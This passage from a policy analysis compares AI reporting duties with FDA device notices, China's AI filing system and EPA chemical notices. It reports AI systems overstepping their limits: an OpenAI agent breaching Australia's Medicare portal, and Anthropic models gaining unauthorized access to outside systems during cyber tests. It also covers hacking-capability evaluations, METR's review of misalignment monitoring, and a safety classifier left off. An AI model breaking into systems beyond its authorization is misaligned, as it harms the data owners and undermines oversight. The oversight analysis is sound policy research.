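A bare duty to "test" would therefore produce many weak tests. A regulator also has to specify how good the tests must be, which is difficult even for simple products. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. Polinsky and Shavell say that a government able to regulate testing perfectly should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could no longer reduce testing. Regulators usually know too little to regulate testing that well.

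The EU tries to rule out weak tests by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, while California leaves the choice of tests to each company.

The largest AI developers may not fit the example well, since many have published commitments to test for biological, cyber and other dangers. A company that stopped testing would have to explain why, and under California's law it could be fined for breaking its framework. Developers also need many of the same tests to find out whether a model is good enough to sell. Outside researchers can test a model after its release, so a company can't count on a hazard staying hidden.

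The example is more realistic for tests that nobody expects a company to run. A company can keep every promise and still skip an unusual experiment, a longer attempt to draw out a dangerous ability, or an extra test of a model that only its staff use. It can also weaken its promises, as companies often did in the framework revisions that Zhu traced. No study has measured how much testing developers have added or dropped because of a reporting duty.

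### How a notice for medical devices became a permission

The United States has turned a duty to notify a regulator into a duty to get its approval before. In 1938, after a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress required drug makers to send the FDA an application before selling a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to assess the drug's safety, and if it found no problem, the drug could go on sale without formal approval. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval for every new drug, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

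Congress required a similar notice for medical devices in 1976. Section 510(k) of the main US law on food, drugs and devices required manufacturers to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device. For the simplest devices, the manufacturer only had to state that the device belonged to the lowest-risk class. If the FDA agreed or did not reply within 90 days, the manufacturer could start selling.

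The 510(k) notice always let the FDA block devices as well as collect information. A new device automatically went into the highest-risk class, which needed full approval, unless it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market when the law passed. So if the FDA rejected the manufacturer's comparison, it could keep the device off the market, at least until the device had full approval. Dickinson reported that Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel in the final stages of drafting, later said that at the time he had "no idea" what "substantially equivalent" meant.

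The 90-day limit caused trouble because the FDA could lose its chance to object by being slow. In one case Dickinson described, a device went on sale on the 91st day and the FDA's objection went out on the 96th. In 1990 Congress changed the law to require an FDA order finding a device equivalent. Under the current regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, a manufacturer may not market a device until it receives that order.

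Section 510(k), which covers medical devices, is an example of a notice requirement that grew into a major form of review before sale, which the Institute of Medicine says Congress did not intend. Between 2003 and 2007, 31% of devices reached the market through section 510(k) and only 1% through full approval, while most of the others were exempt, according to a government audit cited by the Institute.

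The growth came partly from officials wanting more control and partly from a shortage of staff. The FDA could not give every new device a full review, so it interpreted "substantially equivalent" generously and let manufacturers use the easier route. It accepted chains of comparisons, in which a new device resembled a recent one, which resembled an older one, and so on back to 1976. According to the Institute of Medicine, the FDA found only 1% to 4% of the devices in these notices not to be equivalent each year from 1976 to 2009.

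The notice became a permission to sell a device, but that permission does not mean officials have found the device safe. The FDA compares a new device with an older one, and nobody may ever have checked whether the older one was safe. The agency can ask for clinical data if the new device uses different technology, but most do not.

### China's filing system for generative AI

China's system also began as a requirement to notify the government. According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, rules on recommendation algorithms in March 2022 required online services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to file details with the government within ten working days of providing the service. The details included the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

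China extended the filing requirement to generative AI in 2023. The Carnegie Endowment noted that year that China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI all required developers to make a filing and pass a security self-assessment. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* calls registration the most important enforcement tool of the 2023 rules on generative AI, because providers have to document how they comply. Officials can then question providers about even vague duties, such as taking "effective measures" to improve accuracy.

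A national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 says much more about what a good result looks like. It supports the filing system as well as testing and evaluation. According to the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks. An appendix of reference methods describes the tests a provider should prepare:

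- at least 2,000 questions that test the model's outputs for the 31 risks;
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer;
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse.

The provider should update all three sets at least once a month. The 2,000 questions should include at least 50 for each of 17 risks concerning political and other prohibited content or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums total 1,130 questions, so the provider can decide how to distribute the other 870. Because one set contains questions that a model should answer, a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

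A 90% pass rate is not especially strict, since a model can pass even if 100 of 1,000 sampled outputs contain one of the listed risks. Those risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy, unreliable medical information and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The list does not mention help with biological weapons or a model escaping control, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in the ways that the American and European compute-based laws address.

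Officials also have a practical way to enforce the filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, requires launched applications to display the name of the AI model and its filing or registration number, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). A provider whose filing the CAC does not accept has no number to display. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a page by AppInChina, which helps developers launch apps in China, describes filing and registration as an established part of launching an AI product.

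Filed services rose from 346 at the end of March 2025 to 988 at the end of June 2026, which suggests that the system is open to more than a few giant companies. It is harder to know how officials decide. ChinaTalk found that the procedures were poorly formalized and kept changing, which leaves officials room to demand more than the published rules require. The American centre that translated the standard doubts how far China can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

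Neither system uses training compute as a trigger. An American manufacturer must notify the FDA because it wants to sell a device, and a Chinese provider must file because its service could influence the public. The two systems are therefore poor evidence that compute notices naturally grow into permissions, but better evidence of what such a change requires. In the American case, the manufacturer had to wait before selling, and the FDA had a standard to apply and could refuse. China added test questions and a pass rate to its filing, and made the filing number a practical condition of offering a service.

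### Five conditions for safety regulation in practice

A reporting duty works as safety regulation if a bad result changes what a company may do. Five conditions make this more likely:

- the developer must test the model or assess its risks;
- someone other than the developer decides what counts as an adequate test;
- the result has to meet a standard;
- the developer must wait for officials before releasing the model;
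- officials can block the release or order changes.

A safety standard and the power to act on it do the most to turn a duty to report into a duty to be safe. Officials need a standard to say that a company has failed, rather than only that a result is worrying. If they have no power to act, the company can still release the model after failing. A waiting period lets officials act before the public is exposed to the risk.

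The table applies the conditions to the compute-triggered laws and proposals and, for comparison, to the June 2026 order and the two permission systems.

| Law or proposal | Must the developer test? | Who decides what is adequate? | What result is good enough? | Must the release wait? | What can officials do about a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No | NIST, through guidance it never finished | No standard | No | Nothing under the order |
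| BIS's proposed rule | No | BIS could influence this through its questions | No standard | No | Ask more questions |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The Act requires state-of-the-art methods, and the code adds detail | The company's own criteria under the code, which the AI Office can challenge | No | Order changes, restrict the model or impose fines |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | It must assess risks | The ministry, through the decree and guidelines | A general duty to mitigate risks | No | Small fines after the grace period |
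| California's SB 53 | If its framework says so | The developer | The developer's own framework | No | Sue over a broken framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | If its framework says so | The developer | The developer's own framework | No, apart from filing an ownership statement | Seek penalties for violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | If its framework says so | The developer, with yearly audits of compliance | The developer's own framework | No, apart from registration | Seek penalties for violations |
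| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Through its framework | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for frameworks | For the largest developers, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | No, apart from registration | Suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Executive Order 14409 | No; officials test models if the developer agrees | The government | No safety standard | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Nothing under the order |
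| US 510(k) notice | If the FDA needs data | The FDA | Substantial equivalence to a marketed device | Yes | Refuse clearance |
| China's generative AI filing | Yes | The national standard | At least 90% of sampled outputs free of the listed risks | In practice | Apparently refuse the filing |

Neither Executive Order 14110 nor BIS's proposed rule fully meets any of the conditions, so calling either one safety regulation is hard to justify. The best argument for the label relies on officials' questions and informal pressure, which had little time to take effect before Trump revoked the order.

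The EU's system is clearly safety regulation because of the duties in Article 55, not because of the report. The three American states come closest to turning a report into a safety duty, because they require companies to follow their own published frameworks.

None of the compute-triggered laws makes a company wait while officials read its results, whereas the two permission systems do, at least in practice. This is probably the biggest difference between those systems and the AI laws in the table. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would explicitly require government approval before release, rather than rely on a reporting duty to develop into an approval requirement.

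## What regulators gain and lose by keeping reports minimal

A government that does not want to approve AI models before release could instead require only a short notice with facts about compute. No government is known to rely on such a notice alone. The EU's compute notice is about that short, but the EU gets its safety evidence separately. There is therefore no direct evidence of how a purely minimal system performs, though events in 2026 and the American experience with new chemicals give some idea.

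### The case for a short notice

Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^26 operations, or about 94 days on 50,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. A developer can put all these figures on one page before training starts. BIS's longer questionnaire would have taken companies an estimated 333 hours a year or more.

An official can check a minimal report with a calculator, because the compute estimated from the model's size and training data should roughly match the compute estimated from the hardware and training dates. If a developer reported its true hardware and dates but gave its total as 9 × 10^25 to stay below an American-style threshold, the total would not match the hardware estimate. To catch a developer that also lied about its hardware, the official would need records from its cloud or electricity supplier.

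Compute figures are also comparable between companies once the regulator fixes what to count. Test results are much harder to compare. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities, compared that OpenAI model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" group. Depending on which of these accurate results the company reported, an official could conclude that hacking ability had more than quadrupled, more than doubled or not changed. The difficulty labels are not much of a guide either, since the older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

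Keeping reports minimal reduces the harm a leak could do, because the agency holds fewer sensitive documents. A leaked compute notice would do limited damage. Rivals would learn that a large model was coming and roughly when, and a saboteur might learn which data centre to attack. Leaked red-team results could include a working method for breaking into a network, and a leaked description of a company's security would help anyone planning to steal the model's weights.

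Minimal reports also require fewer specialist staff. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. It worked with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Two OpenAI models beat it the first time AISI used it on them. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete. Few governments have people who can build such a test, and an office without them would struggle to judge a company's claim that its own test is good. The same office could process compute notices with an engineer and a couple of clerks.

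An agency that collects results it can't interpret may also appear to have approved them. Suppose a company sends a small office 200 pages of test results in June. Nobody there knows much about biology or hacking, so they file the report away. The company releases the model in September, and in November somebody uses it in an attack. The company can then say that the government had the results for five months and didn't object. Officials who foresee this have a reason to object to any number that looks alarming, whether or not they understand it. A report that gives only a count of chips avoids this problem because it contains no safety results for the agency to appear to approve.

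This is a good argument against giving test results to a weak agency, but a less convincing one against collecting them at all. The agency could state on every receipt that it has not assessed the contents. Minimal reporting would also embarrass the agency somewhat after an attack, because people would ask why officials who knew the model was coming had never asked what it could do.

### What a compute figure leaves out

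AISI published its results for the Zero Energy test network on December 1, 2026. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in earlier test networks, but not in this one, which followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

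| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user could do to a well-run company, though these conditions matter less when comparing the three models.

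Compute notices might have shown that the Astra models took more compute to train than GPT-5.6 Sol, and an official who followed the field could have guessed that they would be better at hacking. But a larger number of operations doesn't indicate that a model will go from never breaking into a hardened network to always doing so. AISI's specialists, who had watched the trend closely, were surprised. The first model to complete an easier test network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

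Waiting for test results also delays the report. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched it within days. A compute notice could have reached officials months earlier, in time to arrange the test.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provides a cleaner example, because it compared two ways of training the same model. Moonshot wanted to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro to the public. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company first removed cyberattack material from the training data to reduce the model's offensive hacking abilities. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%.

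Removing some training data barely changes the number of operations, and may not change it at all if the developer replaces that data. The compute notices for the two versions could therefore have been identical, even though the model's failure rate on the test doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Officials cannot tell from a minimal notice whether a developer took this precaution.

The predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33% on the same test. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in the later stages of training, which used much more compute than before. A regulator that counted only pre-training would have recorded the same compute for both models, although one scored 33% and the other 81%. The EU's cumulative count would have included the extra training, but the higher total would still not have shown what the model had learned.

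The Moonshot case also suggests that a fuller report could mislead officials if it described mitigations but left out test results. If the company had reported only that it had removed cyberattack material, an official might have felt reassured, even though the trimmed model still did more than twice as well on the test as its predecessor.

Supporters of minimal notices can accept all of this. Heim and Koessler, for example, want to use compute only as an initial filter. The evidence from AISI and Moonshot is a problem for a regulator that never examines the models it selects, or has no right to.

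### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website for health data. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. The government revealed the breach in September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response.

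As with the Hugging Face break-in, neither a compute notice nor pre-release test results could have included this. At most, the test results might have shown that the model could break into such a website, and the developer would probably have filed them in Washington or Brussels rather than Canberra.

Australian officials could have learned of the breach promptly only from an incident report, and it would have had to reach the country where the harm occurred. Someone would still have to act on it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on officials' emails and texts, reports delays and worries in Canberra as its headline finding.

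The Medicare case therefore doesn't support requiring fuller reports before release. A government could require a minimal notice before training and strict incident reporting, with no test results, and still learn more about a case like this than it would under Executive Order 14110.

### What METR could check in Anthropic's risk report

The closest test so far of how much officials could learn from safety results, if they received them, comes from Anthropic, which periodically publishes a long report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR, the nonprofit that had commented on BIS's rule, has reviewed several sections with access to nonpublic material. Its staff are specialists, so they probably learned more than most government offices could expect to.

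In October 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that models act on goals their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the reviewers read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

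METR could check whether the argument followed from the evidence in the document, but not whether that evidence was complete, and it couldn't rerun an experiment or question the people who had done the work. An official reading a Model Report or a BIS questionnaire would be in much the same position, apart from any right to ask for more information.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. Jurkovic and colleagues thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator who recorded only that an outside expert agreed with the company would miss most of the useful information in the review.

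The unpublished material particularly changed METR's view of how well Anthropic monitors what its models do inside the company. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and after reading them, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. California's officials receive summaries, so they would not see such examples unless the company volunteered them.

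The public and private versions also differed in the section on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public version said AI was making the research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company had exceeded it. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

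METR had far more access for this second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought they had not crossed it.

An earlier review by METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support the conclusion. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

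Reports can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for about 11 months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers, which are meant to filter out dangerous requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. A list of test scores would not have revealed that the company had left a safeguard off.

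METR caught the miscounted answer, the weak monitoring and the rounding because Anthropic had written its reasoning down. This is a reason to collect results, although someone who favours minimal notices could object that even METR could not confirm the conclusions from the documents.

 

Reading such a report well still takes expert labour, and a short summary tends to lose the parts that matter most.

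### Chemical notices without toxicity data

The longest-running test of minimal reporting comes from the chemical industry. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, an American company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. This premanufacture notice covers the chemical's identity, its intended uses, the amount the company expects to make and how people might come into contact with it. The company must include any test data it already has, but the 1976 law did not require it to run tests first. Clause (C) of Biden's order likewise required companies to report the test results they had, but not to run tests.

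The EPA estimated that only about 15% of the notices it received from companies included health or safety test data, according to a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The EPA had to estimate how toxic each new chemical was likely to be, using models and comparing its molecular structure with those of chemicals already tested. The GAO accepted that this helped to screen chemicals but warned that the models were not always accurate. By 2005 the EPA's reviews had led to some action to reduce risk for roughly one new chemical in ten. But if the EPA did nothing within the 90 days, the company could start production, whether or not anyone had established that the chemical was safe.

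Congress changed this in 2016. The EPA must now reach a decision on every new chemical before a company can make it, so companies can no longer proceed just because the agency hasn't objected. The EPA must restrict a chemical if it has too little information to judge the risk. It can also order tests more easily than before. Congress still did not require a standard set of toxicity data with every notice. The EPA has since missed the 90-day deadline for most of its reviews.

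An AI regulator with only facts about compute would be worse off than the EPA was, because a molecule's structure offers real clues to its toxicity, while the number of operations used in training offers few clues to whether a model can hack a power company. But the EPA has received tens of thousands of notices, and BIS expected no more than 15 companies to be above its thresholds, so an AI office could follow up every notice. Chemical tests also stay useful for decades, whereas AISI's hardest test stopped being useful the first time it was run on the new models.

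### Designs between the two extremes

Alder and Birch are two invented developers, and each carries out the run of 2 × 10^26 operations described earlier. They use the same number of chips, start on March 1 and finish in early June. Alder removes cyberattack material from its training data and Birch does not. In July each company has its model attack a simulated network 12 times. Alder's model breaks in once and Birch's 11 times. Both companies plan to release their models on September 1.

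| Design | What an official knows on March 1 | What an official knows on August 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal notice only | Two identical runs have started | The same |
| Minimal notice, with a power to ask for more | Two identical runs have started | Both results, if the official asked about hacking after the tests |
| Results kept by the company for inspection | Nothing | The results of any company an inspector has visited |
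| Summary with outside verification | Nothing | Both companies call the risk acceptable, and Birch's verifier disagrees |
| Report only when a model crosses a danger level | Nothing | Birch has reported a crossing, if it accepts that there was one |

A regulator could keep reports minimal but have the power to ask for more. BIS planned something similar, with an email followed by questions. If the official sends questions in mid-March and allows 30 days, Alder and Birch can both truthfully answer that they have no results. But the official can use the compute facts, here the start date and the number of chips, to work out that training will end in early June, and ask again in July. The official also has to ask about the right danger, because a question about biological weapons would not distinguish Alder from Birch.

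If companies keep the raw results and the agency inspects them, a hacker who breaks into the agency finds little. But an agency that inspects three of 15 companies a year, chosen at random, has only a 20% chance of visiting a given company in any one year and a 49% chance over three years (1 − 0.8^3). With inspections this infrequent, the penalty for hiding or destroying results would have to be large.

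Preparing material for an outsider can also lead a company to search its own records more thoroughly. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A regulator could not have read that many transcripts but could have asked how Anthropic chose the first 141,000.

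Outside verification gives officials a second opinion without requiring them to become experts, but it takes a lot of work. For its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 weeks of one person's time for one question at one company. Doing the same for 15 companies every quarter would take around 36 people, as many as the EU's whole model evaluation unit had in August.

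Most outside checks are lighter. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, there are too few of them, and any authority they have at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it. The point about authority is the strongest, and a law could address it by giving verifiers a right of access that the company can't withdraw. The staff shortage would take longer to fix because most people who can do this work come from the same small field.

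Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, and that outsiders should produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies. In the example, the official has to take the verifier's word if the verifier reports only that Birch's summary is "inadequate", but not if the verifier reports 11 successes in 12 attempts and describes the network. Publishing more does reduce confidentiality, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

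**Danger levels.** If companies report only when a model reaches a set danger level, officials receive few reports, but each one matters. OpenAI already uses such levels for its own decisions. A model reaches its "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In August, before it had finished testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A law would have to specify whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level. Anthropic's factor of 1.97 raises the same problem, because a company that reports only at 2 would not have reported it.

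The main weakness of requiring reports only when a result crosses a danger level is that a regulator can't tell why a company has sent nothing. Alder would send nothing because its model did poorly at hacking, but so would a third company that had never tested its model, and without a compute notice the regulator might not know that the third company existed. The regulator could fix much of this by requiring a minimal notice before training and, before release, one more line stating which dangers the company tested for and whether any result crossed the level. Alder would report that it had tested and was below the level, Birch would report that it was above, and the third company would have to either lie to the government in writing or admit that it had not tested.
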